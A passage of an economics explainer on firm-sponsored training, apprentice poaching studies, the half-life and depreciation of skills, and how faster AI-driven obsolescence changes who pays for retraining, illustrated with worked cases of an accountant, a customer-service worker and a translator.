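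Four out of five firms that lost apprentices to poaching did so only once in five years. Poaching usually happened when the firm was going through a temporary downturn and couldn't make a good offer, and a year later the firm was keeping as many of its apprentices as before. Victims didn't change apprentices' pay, and they took on fewer new apprentices only if they had lost one in an expensive blue-collar trade. A revised version, Mohrenweiser, Zwick and Backes-Gellner (2013), *Poaching and Firm-sponsored Training*, reports that victims in general took on slightly fewer new apprentices and tended to be large firms that paid well. The published article, Mohrenweiser, Zwick and Backes-Gellner (2019), *Poaching and Firm-Sponsored Training*, finds that victims hardly change their training.

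The 2.9 percent is a lower limit. The comparison requires at least one apprentice who left and one who stayed, so it leaves out firms with a single apprentice and firms that lost all of theirs, which may be the most exposed to poaching. It also assumes that small differences in apprentices' pay, about €2.40 a day on an average of €28, reflect ability. The better-paid apprentices who stayed tended to earn more as skilled workers, which supports this assumption.

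A more serious limitation is that only firms with apprentices can appear in the data. A firm that never took trainees because it expected to lose them doesn't count as a victim of poaching, and neither does a firm that raises pay in time to keep its best apprentice. Poaching could therefore be rare because nobody attempts it or because firms take expensive steps to prevent it.

### Why firms train less where employers are close together

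If the fear of losing workers reduces training, firms with many similar employers nearby should train less, and several studies find that they do. Muehlemann (2008), in *Firm-sponsored Training and Poaching Externalities in Regional Labor Markets*, used surveys of 7,593 firms and defined a region around each of 67 Swiss towns as every place within 30 minutes by car. Firms were less likely to train apprentices where there were more firms in the same industry nearby. The effect was stronger on whether a firm trained at all than on how many apprentices it took. Swiss firms have reason to think about departures, since only 37 percent of apprentices are still with the firm a year after finishing.

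A follow-up by Muehlemann and Wolter (2011), *Firm-sponsored training and poaching externalities in regional labor markets*, found that the threat of poaching mattered only where the employer paid for the training. Most Swiss apprentices do enough useful work to cover their cost, so their employers lose nothing when they leave. This is good evidence that firms worry about departures rather than other disadvantages of a crowded region, such as high rents, which should also deter firms whose apprentices cover their cost.

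In Italy, Brunello and De Paola found less employer-paid training in provinces with more workers per square kilometer. To rule out that training had attracted employers, they used population patterns from around 1900 to predict today's. However, Stockinger and Zwick, who review this work, note that density did not reduce training in Italy's industrial districts, where neighboring firms cooperate and poaching would damage their relationship.

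Stockinger and Zwick then combined the two kinds of evidence for Germany, using the records of about 135,000 people who finished apprenticeships. A 10 percent increase in the number of nearby employers was associated with 0.2 to 0.5 percent fewer apprentices per firm, compared with about 2 percent in Switzerland. The German figures include only firms that train, so they miss the firms that gave up training altogether, which account for most of the Swiss effect. The same increase in nearby employers raised a firm's yearly risk of losing someone to poaching by about 4 percent, from 2.6 to 2.7 firms in a hundred. Firms that lost someone this way trained as much over the next three years as they had before.

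Poaching in the narrow sense is more common where employers are close together, but it is too rare to explain why those firms train less. Stockinger and Zwick offer other reasons. More apprentices leave their firms in these regions, whether or not a rival has outbid the firm. Those who leave are better workers than the leavers elsewhere, and their next employers pay them less relative to their ability. Firms there also pay apprentices more, and that money is wasted if the apprentices leave. Firms can also hire apprentices trained by nearby employers instead of training their own.

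This doesn't show that the loss from poaching is small. In the training firm's rule, $q$ includes every departure, and an apprentice who leaves without a bidding war still takes the training to an employer that didn't pay for it. A firm that hires other firms' apprentices because they are plentiful and cheap gets the gain that the training firms leave out of their calculations. Some of these departures are worthwhile, though, because they put people in jobs that suit them better. Nobody has used the density studies to work out how much training is missing rather than moved elsewhere.

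### From apprentices to people with scarce AI skills

These studies follow people at the start of their careers, and none covers AI skills. Mohrenweiser and colleagues deliberately left out the poaching of experts, which firms often use to acquire knowledge another company has developed. When a specialist who built a company's AI systems moves to a competitor, the old employer may lose much more than it spent on training.

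Apprentices also tend to stay in the region where they trained, while density increases job changes more among highly qualified workers. When a German firm loses an apprentice, it is usually in a bad year for that firm, when rivals are doing better. If a skill is scarce everywhere, rivals have reason to make offers every year, even to workers at firms that are doing well. For all these reasons, 2.9 percent is probably too low for AI specialists, though the German data don't show by how much.

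Other differences make poaching less likely. An apprentice has exam grades to show a new employer, while much of what people learn about AI at work comes without a certificate. Poachers will also pay large premiums only for skills that take a long time to learn. In the accountant's case, a rival can send one of its own accountants on the same short course for $4,000, so it has little reason to offer much more than that to attract someone who has already taken it.

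High pay elsewhere can even increase training. In 2002 Switzerland opened its labor market to people commuting from Germany, and many skilled workers in the German border regions took jobs there. Neuber-Pohl, Pregaldini and colleagues (2026), in *Employment prospects and firm-based training*, found that the affected German firms then took on more apprentices without raising their pay. The likely reason is that better prospects after training made more young people want to train. Something similar could happen with AI skills if workers can learn them cheaply on the job. Better prospects would help less when the firm has to pay for an expensive course and then keep the worker long enough to recover the money.

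Ordinary turnover can deter the employer from training even the accountant. The employer keeps $1,200 a year from the course, so if accountants leave at a rate of 30 percent a year, it can expect to collect $1,200 ÷ 0.30 = $4,000 from each one it trains. That only just covers the cost, even if the tool never goes out of date.

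## What the half-life of a skill means and how fast skills lose value

The accountant's tool will eventually go out of date, and the course will then add less than $200 a month. A skill's market value is how much more employers will pay someone who has it than a similar worker who doesn't, and its *half-life* is how long that value takes to halve. If the half-life is two years, a skill worth $200 a month today will be worth $100 in two years and $50 in four.

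Economists more often work with the *depreciation rate*, the yearly rate at which a skill loses value. Let $V_0$ be the value today, $V(t)$ the value after $t$ years, $h$ the half-life in years and $\delta$ the depreciation rate:

$$V(t) = V_0\,e^{-\delta t} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \delta = \frac{0.693}{h}$$

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Half-life | Depreciation rate | Value lost in the first year | What remains of $200 a month after three years |
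|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.9% a year | 6.7% | $162 |
| 2 years | 34.7% a year | 29.3% | $71 |
| 1 year | 69.3% a year | 50% | $25 |

The first year's loss is smaller than the depreciation rate because the rate applies at every moment to a value that has already shrunk.

### Forgetting, new facts, new requirements and falling prices

People also use "half-life" for three other kinds of loss, which can happen without a fall in a skill's market value. One is forgetting. The British recruiter Blue Arrow takes a five-year half-life to mean that workers forget at least half of a skill they haven't practiced for five years. There is little research behind any such number. *On the Forgetting of College Academics* (Subirana, Bagiati and Sarma, 2017) reports that a preliminary search found no rigorous published evidence on how much unused college knowledge people retain in the long term.

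Knowledge can also go out of date while the worker remembers it perfectly. Researchers estimate how fast this happens from how quickly readers stop citing or downloading older publications. CFA Institute (2020) collected half-life estimates including 7.5 years for psychology books, 9.4 for economics books and 18.4 for the literature of psychoanalysis. The longer half-life for psychoanalysis doesn't mean that a psychoanalyst's training keeps its market value longer than an economist's.

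Employers also change which skills they ask for. The World Economic Forum's *Skill, re-skill and re-skill again* (2017) predicted that 35 percent of the skills workers need would change by 2020. That prediction is about job requirements, which can change without skills losing value. An employer can add a requirement without raising pay, or drop one because every applicant now meets it.

The translator in case C has suffered the kind of loss that the half-life is supposed to measure. The translator hasn't forgotten any vocabulary, the two languages have hardly changed, and clients still want accurate translations. The price of translation fell because software now does similar work for much less, so more practice wouldn't bring back the translator's old wage.

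### Steady decay and sudden loss

The formula describes a skill that loses a little value every month. Many skills instead keep their full value until something replaces them. Suppose the accountant's tool stays in use until a better product drives it out, and that the chance of this happening is the same every year. If $\lambda$ is the yearly rate of such replacements, the probability that the skill still has value after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and its expected value is

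$$V_0\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

This is the decay formula with $\lambda$ in place of $\delta$. A skill with a 29.3 percent chance of becoming worthless each year has the same expected value as one that fades with a half-life of two years. If either skill starts out worth $200 a month, its expected total earnings are about $6,900.

The worker's risk is very different, though. If the accountant pays the $4,000 for the course and receives the whole $200 a month, a skill that fades steadily repays the money after about 30 months. If the skill can vanish suddenly, the accountant recovers the money after 20 months if the tool lasts that long, but there is a 44 percent chance that it won't.

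An employer that trains people in many different tools can expect their skills to lose value at close to the average rate. The average is less useful to an employer that has trained 200 people in one tool, because all 200 lose the skill's value at the same time. Most workers have only a few marketable skills, so they can't spread the risk either.

A skill can both fade gradually and face a risk of sudden loss, in which case the two rates add up. A skill that fades with a ten-year half-life and also faces a replacement rate of 10 percent a year has a combined rate of 16.9 percent, so its expected value halves in about four years. Holding $\lambda$ constant is a simplification, because the chance of sudden loss probably rises as AI systems get closer to doing a task well.

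### Where the five-year figure comes from

Consulting firms often write that the half-life of a skill is five years, or two and a half for technical skills. The idea began with engineers, and some early figures were just as short. In the early 1960s, Time magazine quoted an estimate of about ten years for new engineering graduates. A 1971 newspaper article, *Working world's obsolescence*, gave four to seven years for engineers who graduated in 1960 and said the half-life was longer in accounting.

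In May 1969 a professor named Zelikoff published an article on the obsolescence of engineers. According to ERE's *Let's not obsess about disappearing skills*, an opinion piece on a recruitment site, Zelikoff tracked how quickly course names changed in five engineering programs. A reader writing in ATD's *Letters to the Editor* (1969) took the result to mean that graduates lose about 10 percent a year in the early years after their degree, which would be a half-life of about seven years. But a university can rename a course without changing what its former students can earn.

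The two-and-a-half-year figure probably comes from an expert estimate cited in Smerdon's *Lifelong Learning for Engineers*. The experts estimated that half of an engineer's technical knowledge would become obsolete in 7.5 years for mechanical engineers, 5 for electrical engineers and 2.5 for software engineers. Smerdon doesn't name the experts or their method, and dates the estimate to a decade before the article. The article mentions Andersen Consulting, which was renamed in 2001, so the estimate can't be much later than 1990.

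The consulting and insurance company Gallagher traces the five-year figure for skills in general to *A New Culture of Learning*, a 2011 book co-written by John Seely Brown, a former chief scientist at Xerox. In a 2013 TD Magazine interview, *John Seely Brown*, Brown repeated the figure and referred to the book, but gave no measurement to support it.

In 2017 a World Economic Forum article advised workers what to do "if the half-life of a job skill is about five years". Two years later, in *The enterprise guide to closing the skills gap*, LaPrade, Mertens and colleagues told IBM's clients that the half-life "is estimated to be five years", citing only the Forum's article. They also defined half-life in two ways, as the time it takes for a skill to lose half its value or for half the knowledge to become irrelevant. In 2020 the BCG Henderson Institute used the five-year figure in *Why It's Time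 to Bring Learning to the C-Suite* to calculate that 1 billion jobs would need to be reconfigured within ten years.

Nobody in this chain measured the market value of a skill. Five years may still be about right for some skills, but the number was already in circulation in 2011, so it can't be evidence that AI is making skills lose value faster.

### What wages show

Economists measure market value by looking at pay. If a qualification loses value, people who earned it long ago should have a smaller pay advantage over unqualified workers than people who earned it recently. Walter and Lee (2021), in *Human capital depreciation and job tasks*, tested this with a German household survey that ran from 1984 to 2017. Each extra year since leaving education reduced the advantage by 1.1 percent of pay for people with vocational training, 1.2 percent for university graduates and 1.4 percent for people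 with higher vocational qualifications.

Economists measure pay differences in *log points*; for small differences, one log point is about 1 percent. In the German estimates, vocational training starts with a pay advantage of 48.8 log points and loses 1.1 a year, so half of the advantage is gone after about 22 years. The same calculation gives about 25 years for a university degree and 20 for a higher vocational qualification. Dividing 0.693 by 0.011, the usual half-life formula, would wrongly give 63 years, because the 1.1 percent is a share of the worker's total pay, and the skill accounts for only part of that pay.

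Walter and Lee also collected earlier estimates. Some come from the same comparison of pay advantages, and others from a mathematical model of how a person's stock of skill grows and shrinks, which gives the stock's depreciation rate directly.

| Where | What loses value | Method | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1984–2017 | Qualifications | Pay advantage | 1.1–1.4% |
| Spain, 1995 and 2002 | Schooling | Pay advantage | 0.7%, then 0.4% |
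| Spain, 1995 and 2002 | Work experience | Pay advantage | 3.8%, then 1.8% |
| OECD countries, 1980–2005 | Skills, by sector | Pay advantage | 1–6% |
| Spain | Stock of skill | Model | 1.2–1.5% |
| Switzerland | General skills | Model | 0.6–0.7% |
| Switzerland | Occupation-specific skills | Model | 0.9–1.0% |
| Britain and the Netherlands | Education | Model | 11–17% |

The conversion formula does apply to the model-based estimates. It gives half-lives of 46 to 58 years in Spain and about 70 to 115 years in Switzerland, but only four to six years in Britain and the Netherlands. Groot's 1998 estimate for Britain and the Netherlands is the only wage-based one here that is close to the consultants' five years. Walter and Lee attribute the spread to differences in measurement, period and data.

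Results for particular kinds of work are even less settled. In their 2021 paper, Walter and Lee found fast depreciation in analytical jobs such as programming, and little in interactive jobs such as lobbying. The journal version, *How Susceptible are Skills to Obsolescence?* (Walter and Lee, 2022), uses the same survey but reverses the order, with the highest rates in interactive jobs, around 2 percent a year, and about half that in analytical jobs. In both versions, occupational training loses value faster than general schooling, which agrees with the Swiss result.

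Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used nearly all online US job advertisements to measure how much the skills listed for each occupation changed between 2007 and 2019. In their model, experience raises pay through learning on the job and lowers it through obsolescence, so pay should grow more slowly over a career in occupations that change quickly. They found that the pay advantage of graduates in computer science, engineering and business shrinks rapidly after college. The study connects changing skill requirements to pay, but it measures the pay advantage of a whole degree rather than the value of individual skills, and its data end before generative AI.

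### Pay in AI-exposed jobs since 2022

The most direct evidence on generative AI comes from *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026). The paper uses US pay data from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Before the release, a year of schooling added about 7.5 log points to pay in the most exposed occupations. Afterwards, this return fell by 0.55 log points relative to the least exposed ones, or about 7 percent of its former value. A four-year degree that added 30 log points would now add about 28.

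The two groups had moved in parallel before the release, and a placebo test dated to the start of the pandemic showed no effect, so AI is a plausible cause. The drop appeared within the first year, which looks more like a one-time fall than a steady decline, so dividing the 7 percent by the years since 2022 would not give a meaningful depreciation rate.

The data also leave out the worst losses, because the 7 percent figure covers only people who kept working in exposed occupations. A translator who loses that job and takes one in a shop no longer counts as a translator, so the $12,000 drop in pay is not included in the comparison.

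The pay for a skill can fall even when AI makes the people who have it more productive. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports that exposure to AI, taken alone, was associated with higher pay, but that this advantage was much smaller in occupations with intense competition for jobs. The paper's explanation is that AI helps less skilled people do the work, so more of them apply, and skills that used to set an applicant apart no longer do.

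### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define "skill". A degree teaches writing, arithmetic and the habit of learning, which last for decades, along with software skills that last a few years. Suppose $150 of the accountant's $200 a month comes from knowing the tool's menus and quirks, with a half-life of one year, and $50 comes from knowing how to spot an error in a set of accounts, with a half-life of ten years. The total falls to $100 after 17 months, but takes another 27 months to fall to $50. A mixture like this has no single half-life, and the measured half-life is longer when the measurement starts later.

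Pay also reflects workers' efforts to keep their skills current. *Does skill obsolescence increase the risk of employment loss?* followed older workers and found that those who said their skills were becoming obsolete were no more likely than others to lose their jobs. These workers learned more at work and took more training, which reduced their risk. A low depreciation rate in wage data can therefore mean that skills last, or that workers and employers keep paying to replace them. Wage data alone can't separate these explanations, and the second matters a good deal for the cost of retraining.

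These averages also obscure sudden losses. If one worker in a hundred loses the whole value of a skill each year and the other 99 lose nothing, the average falls by 1 percent, just as it would if every worker's skill lost 1 percent of its value. Nearly all the estimates use data from before 2022, when fewer skills were at risk of replacement by software. None gives the half-life of skill with a particular AI product, so any figure for the accountant's course is an assumption.

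### A skill that AI overtook and one it made more valuable

Volunteers who reverse-engineer video games rebuild a game's source code from the finished program, which used to take teams years. In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* that hobbyists were now doing this with AI. The site decomp.dev, where many of them collaborated, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

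Most of these volunteers were unpaid, so the half-life of their skill can't be measured by a falling wage. Their skill was scarce for years, and then the scarcity disappeared quickly. A half-life estimated from the earlier years would have been long and would have given no warning of the loss. The work suits AI well because a computer can check the rebuilt code against the original, as TechSpot explained in *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026). Skills whose results a computer can check are probably more exposed to sudden loss than skills whose results need a person's judgment. An accountant has both kinds, since software can confirm that the books balance more easily than it can tell whether an estimate of bad debts is reasonable.

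Judgment learned through practice seems to have gained value, at least early in a career. Levy Yeyati and colleagues give the example of a caseworker who learns which clients need closer follow-up. In the exposed occupations, a year of experience added 0.26 log points more than before for people about three years into their careers, but 0.12 log points less for people 25 years in. They suggest that AI makes written knowledge easier to get and so raises the value of the judgment needed to use it, while routines built around older technology lose value.

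These figures measure the effect of one more year of experience, so they don't mean that experienced workers now earn less. Added up, they imply that someone with 18 years of experience has gained nearly 3 percent relative to a newcomer in the same occupation, and that the gain disappears only after about 36 years. Employment seems to be moving in a similar direction. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Graduate Premium* (2026) reports that the accounting firm PwC analyzed more than a billion job advertisements and found that jobs where AI raises the expertise required grew twice as fast as jobs where AI lowers it.

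A skill that is gaining value has no half-life, and its depreciation rate is negative while the gain lasts. The gain may end if AI systems learn to make the judgments the skill requires. It may also depend on workers still getting practice, which is less certain when AI does the tasks they used to learn from.

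## How a shorter half-life changes who will pay

Whoever pays for training gets the money back later, through higher pay or higher profits. A shorter half-life leaves less to get back, so everyone is less willing to pay. It affects workers more than employers, because an employer that loses a fifth of its staff every year was never counting on profits ten years away, while a worker who takes the skill from job to job may have been counting on higher pay for that long.

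The following calculation is an illustration that uses round numbers, not estimates. It adds steady skill decay to the standard model, in which pay rises by only part of what training adds to output and workers sometimes leave.

### How the worker and the employers divide the value

Suppose that training adds $G$ dollars a year to a worker's output at first, and that this gain shrinks at the depreciation rate $\delta$. Money that arrives later is worth less today, and $r$ is the yearly rate at which people discount it. The gain $t$ years from now is then worth $G\,e^{-(r+\delta)t}$ today. Adding up all future years gives the total value of the training:

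$$\text{Total} = \frac{G}{r+\delta}$$

Let $b$ be the share of the gain that goes into the worker's pay, at the present employer and at every later one. The worker's part is

$$\text{Worker} = \frac{b\,G}{r+\delta}$$

The training firm keeps the remaining share, $1-b$, but only while the worker stays. Let $s$ now stand for the separation rate, the yearly rate at which workers leave a firm by quitting or being laid off. (In Becker's pay formula the same letter meant the employer's share of the cost.) The chance that the worker is still there after $t$ years is $e^{-st}$, so departures reduce the firm's return just as faster depreciation would:

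$$\text{Training firm} = \frac{(1-b)\,G}{r+\delta+s}$$

Later employers get the rest, which is the poaching loss. These formulas assume that the worker has a long career ahead and goes straight from one job to the next.

With $G$ = $10,000, $b$ = 0.5, $r$ = 5 percent and $s$ = 20 percent, the value divides as follows.

| Half-life | Total | Worker | Training firm | Later employers | Later employers' share |
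|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $83,800 | $41,900 | $15,700 | $26,200 | 31% |
| 2 years | $25,200 | $12,600 | $8,400 | $4,200 | 17% |
| 1 year | $13,500 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $1,400 | 11% |

As a skill's half-life falls from ten years to one, the worker's part shrinks by 84 percent and the firm's by 66 percent. Later employers' part shrinks the most, because the skill is usually obsolete by the time the worker reaches them. Poaching therefore gives firms less reason to limit training, even though they train less.

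Suppose that the accountant's $4,000 course (case A) and the customer-service worker's $12,000 move (case B) each add $10,000 in the first year. The employer would pay for the accountant's course at all three half-lives, since even a skill with a one-year half-life brings it $5,300. It would pay for the customer-service worker's move only at the ten-year half-life. At two years, the employer's share of the gain is $3,600 less than the cost of the move, but the worker would still come out $600 ahead after paying the full cost.

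With a half-life of one year, neither would pay for the retraining alone, although it is worth $13,500 and costs $12,000. Their combined share of that value is $12,029, so splitting the cost would gain them only $29 in total, which almost any difficulty in reaching an agreement would use up.

Published models contain a similar effect on poaching. In the model of Belan and Cheron (2014), firms pay for portable skills that workers may lose while unemployed. Faster skill loss reduces the loss from poaching, but it increases the loss from firms ignoring another benefit of training, which is that trained people find new jobs sooner after a layoff. Faster skill loss therefore does not necessarily call for higher training subsidies.

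### How large the gain has to be

In the earlier calculations, the accountant's course was worth $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, which is much less than $10,000. The formulas can be rearranged to show how much value a course must add in its first year, per $1,000 of cost, before anyone will pay for it.

| Half-life | Worth doing at all | Worker would pay alone | Firm would pay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
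| 10 years | $119 | $239 | $639 |
| 2 years | $397 | $793 | $1,193 |
| 1 year | $743 | $1,486 | $1,886 |

The accountant's course adds $2,400 a year, or $600 for every $1,000 it costs. If the skill has a ten-year half-life, the accountant would pay the full cost but the employer wouldn't. With a two-year half-life, the course is still worth taking, but only if they share the cost. With a one-year half-life, it isn't worth buying.

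The firm's threshold also depends on how much of the gain goes to raises. If only a fifth did, the firm's share of a $10,000 skill with a two-year half-life would be $13,400, and it would pay the whole $12,000 to retrain the customer-service worker.

That worker's new skill is mostly specific to the firm. If it were purely specific, the gain would disappear when the worker left, so departures would reduce the worker's return as much as the firm's. If the two split the gain evenly, each would get $15,700 at a ten-year half-life, $8,400 at two years and $5,300 at one. At two years the worker would no longer have reason to pay the $12,000 cost of retraining alone, and the two would have to share it, as Becker expected for specific skills. At one year the retraining would be worth $10,600 in total, less than it costs. Because the skill is only mostly specific, the real figures lie somewhere between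 these and those for a fully portable skill.

### Paying for the same skill again and again

A worker has to retrain repeatedly to keep a fading skill useful. Suppose the worker takes a new course every time the gain has halved, and each course restores the full $10,000. The gain then falls from $10,000 to $5,000 between courses and averages about $7,200 a year, whatever the half-life. A shorter half-life raises the yearly cost, though, because the worker needs courses more often.

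| Half-life | Courses in 30 years | Accountant, cost per year | Customer-service worker, cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 | $400 | $1,200 |
| 2 years | 15 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 1 year | 30 | $4,000 | $12,000 |

Over 30 years, the accountant's courses cost $12,000 if the skill's half-life is ten years and $120,000 if it is one year. Retraining the customer-service worker still yields a net gain of $1,200 a year at a two-year half-life, but a net loss of $4,800 a year at a one-year half-life.

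With a one-year half-life, it would be better to retrain less often and let the skill lapse between courses. One course every five years costs an average of $2,400 a year and adds an average of $2,800 a year, but for the last three years the skill is worth less than a quarter of what it was worth when new.

Employers have less reason to pay for a refresher than for the first course, because a refresher adds only what has been lost since. If the accountant's skill has fallen by half after one year, restoring it is worth $2,650 to the firm and costs $4,000. The firm that gladly paid for the first course would wait at least two years before paying for another. (Refreshers may also be cheaper than first courses, since people remember some of what they learned, and then the firm would pay sooner.)

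The translator in case C could not keep up this way. Changing occupation takes fifteen months, so doing it after every three years of work would take up 29 percent of the translator's remaining career.

### Workers with fewer years left

Retirement ends the return on training, so age should matter too. If a worker has $n$ years left, the total value becomes

$$\frac{G}{r+\delta}\left(1-e^{-(r+\delta)n}\right)$$

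The same expression appears in Ben-Porath's 1967 model of how people invest in skills over a lifetime. *Technological Change and the Skill Acquisition of Young Workers* (Bartel and Sicherman, 1995) uses that model to study the effects of new technology.

Suppose the translator's new occupation pays $51,000, which is $15,000 more than the best job the translator could get without retraining. No employer shares the cost, so the translator keeps the whole gain. Retraining costs $60,000 and is worth the following amounts.

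| Working years left | 20-year half-life | 3-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $163,200 | $53,400 |
| 10 | $101,200 | $50,200 |
| 5 | $61,100 | $40,300 |

Retraining in a long-lasting skill pays off well for a 35-year-old and barely for a 60-year-old, but retraining in a skill with a three-year half-life loses money for both. A worker with ten working years left gets 38 percent less value from the long-lasting skill than one with 30 left, but only 6 percent less from the short-lived skill, because most of its value is gone within ten years. The translator breaks even if the skill's half-life is about three and a half years with 30 working years left, or four years with ten left.

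Faster obsolescence weakens a common argument for retraining young workers first, which is that they have more time to use a new skill. The extra time matters little if the skill doesn't last.

Employers consider age similarly, but turnover shortens their horizon further. With a ten-year half-life and a 20 percent separation rate, the insurer would still pay for the customer-service worker's move until about four and a half years before retirement.

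In *Life cycle training and equilibrium unemployment* (Chéron and Terriau, 2016), employers become selective earlier. The model follows workers from their first job to a fixed retirement age. Skills go out of date during unemployment, and a firm that hires someone with outdated skills decides whether to pay for training that raises output by 10 percent. With figures for the French economy, firms in the model become noticeably choosier about whom they train from about age 45. An earlier version, *Search frictions and (in)efficient vocational training over the life-cycle*, uses different inputs and puts the sharp change at 50, with retirement at 62. Skills in the model last as long as the job does, and only about 14 percent of jobs end each year, so retirement cuts off more of the return than in the insurer's case.

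Chéron and Terriau argue that firms cut back on training too early. Some of the workers whom firms decline to train would have taken the skill to later employers or found their next job sooner, and firms don't count either benefit when they decide. In the paper's main case, the gap between firms' training and the efficient level grows for workers aged 52 to 58, then disappears close to retirement, when a trained worker has no time left to move to another employer.

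### Cheaper teaching, bigger gains and more layoffs

AI may also make learning cheaper. If it halved the cost of the customer-service worker's retraining to $6,000, the employer would pay at a two-year half-life and the worker at a one-year half-life. But an AI tutor replaces the teaching more easily than the trainee's time, which is two-thirds of the cost here. Even with free teaching, retraining would cost $8,000, slightly less than the employer's part of $8,400 at a two-year half-life.

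Free teaching and materials would reduce the translator's cost to $45,000. Retraining would then leave the translator about $5,000 ahead, even with a three-year half-life and ten years left. Halving the months of study would save more, because lost income is three-quarters of the total cost.

These savings assume that people learn as much from the cheaper teaching. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, cite an experiment in which high-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems than classmates without it, but scored lower than those classmates once the tutor was taken away. A tutor like that reduces what students learn as well as the cost of teaching them.

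AI can also make a skill more valuable while shortening its life, and the formal model of Levy Yeyati and colleagues includes both effects. If the gain from the customer-service worker's training doubled to $20,000 a year, the employer's part at a two-year half-life would be $16,800, enough to cover the cost. At one year, the employer's part would be $10,600, which is too little, but the worker's part would be $13,500, which is enough. When a skill's half-life drops from two years to one, the yearly gain has to rise by 58 percent for the employer to stay willing to pay, and by 87 percent for the worker.

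More layoffs would reduce what employers are willing to spend. If the separation rate doubled to 40 percent, the employer's part of a ten-year skill would fall from $15,700 to $9,600, and the employer would no longer pay for the customer-service worker's retraining at any of the three half-lives. The employer's part of a one-year skill would fall only from $5,300 to $4,400, so the employer would still pay for the accountant's retraining.

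But a firm often lays workers off because their skills have lost value. Adding the full layoff rate to the depreciation rate would then count the same loss twice, so the firm's return would fall by less than these figures indicate.

The worker may lose more than the formulas allow, since a layoff can mean months without pay. *Training, technological changes, and displacement* examines why technological change displaced many older US workers in the 1990s. Long-serving workers' pay includes a share of the return on their specific skills. When new technology makes those skills obsolete, firms can no longer profitably keep these workers at their old pay, so they dismiss them. These workers had earned more than other displaced workers, and they lost more afterwards. Workers who accept low pay while learning a specific skill, in return for high pay later, therefore risk losing that later pay.

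The formulas also treat the separation rate as fixed, although training can affect whether people stay. In the model of Singh and colleagues, two firms pay the same wages and compete for workers by giving them more practice at tasks that AI could do better. Workers' freedom to move lowers investment in practice when they care little about what a job teaches them, as Becker would expect, but can raise it when they care a lot. A firm whose workers can't leave invests most in the least skilled, so that they can step in when the AI fails, while a firm that competes for workers may invest most in the more skilled, who have more to gain from further practice.

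### The value of waiting

The translator doesn't have to decide immediately. Waiting a year would show whether AI is about to take over the new occupation as well. Becker noted in 1964 that the wish for more information "provides an incentive to postpone any risky investment". Jacobs (2007), in *Real options and human capital investment*, turned this idea into a formal model. (This is not the Jacobs who wrote about AI and retraining in 2025.)

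In the model, someone can enroll in a course now or a year from now. After a year, the yearly return rises or falls, then stays at its new level permanently. Students cannot recover their tuition or lost earnings. A person who enrolls now therefore gives up the chance to stay out if the return falls, and needs a higher return to compensate.

Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent and the return has an even chance of rising or falling by half. Someone who must decide now should enroll if the expected annual return is at least 4.8 percent of the cost. Someone who can wait should enroll now only if it is at least 8.7 percent. The people in the model care only about the average outcome, so a dislike of risk doesn't explain the difference.

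The 8.7 percent would stay the same if the return might double instead of rising by half. Someone who waits can still enroll if the return rises, so the size of the rise doesn't affect the choice between enrolling now and waiting. Only the chance and size of a fall affect it. Economists call this the *bad news principle*.

Suppose the translator has 30 working years left, and there is an even chance that AI will wipe out the new occupation's $15,000 pay advantage within a year. If the advantage survives, it has a 20-year half-life. Retraining now costs $60,000 and is worth either $163,200 or nothing, so the expected profit is $21,600. Waiting to see whether the advantage survives, and retraining only if it does, raises the expected profit to $48,500. With ten working years left, retraining now would lose $9,400 on average, while waiting would bring an expected profit of $16,400.

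Waiting a year helps only if the outlook becomes clearer in that time. Otherwise, the translator has earned the lower wage for a year without benefit. Jacobs says the main results still hold when the uncertainty never clears up completely.

Waiting is worth much less for a short course because little money is at stake. The accountant risks $4,000 and can find out whether the tool is useful by using it.

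Jacobs also reviews research on education that people take in stages. If people learn from each stage whether to continue, they will accept a lower return on the early stages. Dividing a long retraining program into short courses should therefore attract people who would otherwise wait. This works only if the early courses have some value by themselves, and half a plumbing course may have none.

By the same reasoning, subsidies are less effective than the standard model predicts, because a subsidy lowers the cost of enrolling next year as well as the cost of enrolling now.

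### Expected and unexpected change

According to the formulas, faster depreciation reduces training if nothing else changes. Bartel and Sicherman asked whether this happens in practice. They pointed out that theory can't determine whether training falls, because new technology may also make skills more productive or training cheaper.

They followed young American men who worked in manufacturing between 1987 and 1992. Surveys don't record how fast technology is changing in each person's job, so the economists used six measures for the person's industry: two estimates of productivity growth, the share of investment that went into computers, research spending relative to sales, the use of patents, and research managers' ratings of how quickly new production methods had arrived.

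In an average year, 11.1 percent of the men received formal training from their company. The share was 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points higher in industries that scored one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on one of the measures. The links were strongest for research spending, patents and one of the productivity series.

The faster-changing industries trained more people rather than giving longer courses, and the additional trainees were mostly people who had received no training the year before. The gap in training between more and less educated workers was also smaller in these industries. The economists also found the link between faster change and training among production workers who had been with their employer for more than a year, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because these industries use more complicated equipment that new employees must learn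 once.

This evidence has limited application to AI. The effect was concentrated among production workers, only 6.7 percent of whom received training each year. The economists found no clear effect for other staff, who are more similar to the workers now exposed to AI. The typical course lasted 40 hours, so it is comparable to the accountant's course but not to the other two cases.

More able people may also choose industries where technology changes quickly. In *Technological Change and the Labor Market* (1999), a later summary of their research, Bartel and Sicherman report that this choice explains most of the higher pay in those industries. It probably doesn't explain the training result, which hardly changed when they accounted for ability test scores.

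There is some sign that employers respond to AI in the same way. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers told some firms how exposed their work was to automation. Those firms were about 5 percentage points more likely to plan further staff training, from a base of 76 percent. The result covers plans rather than spending. Most of the people surveyed preferred learning new tools in their current field to changing careers.

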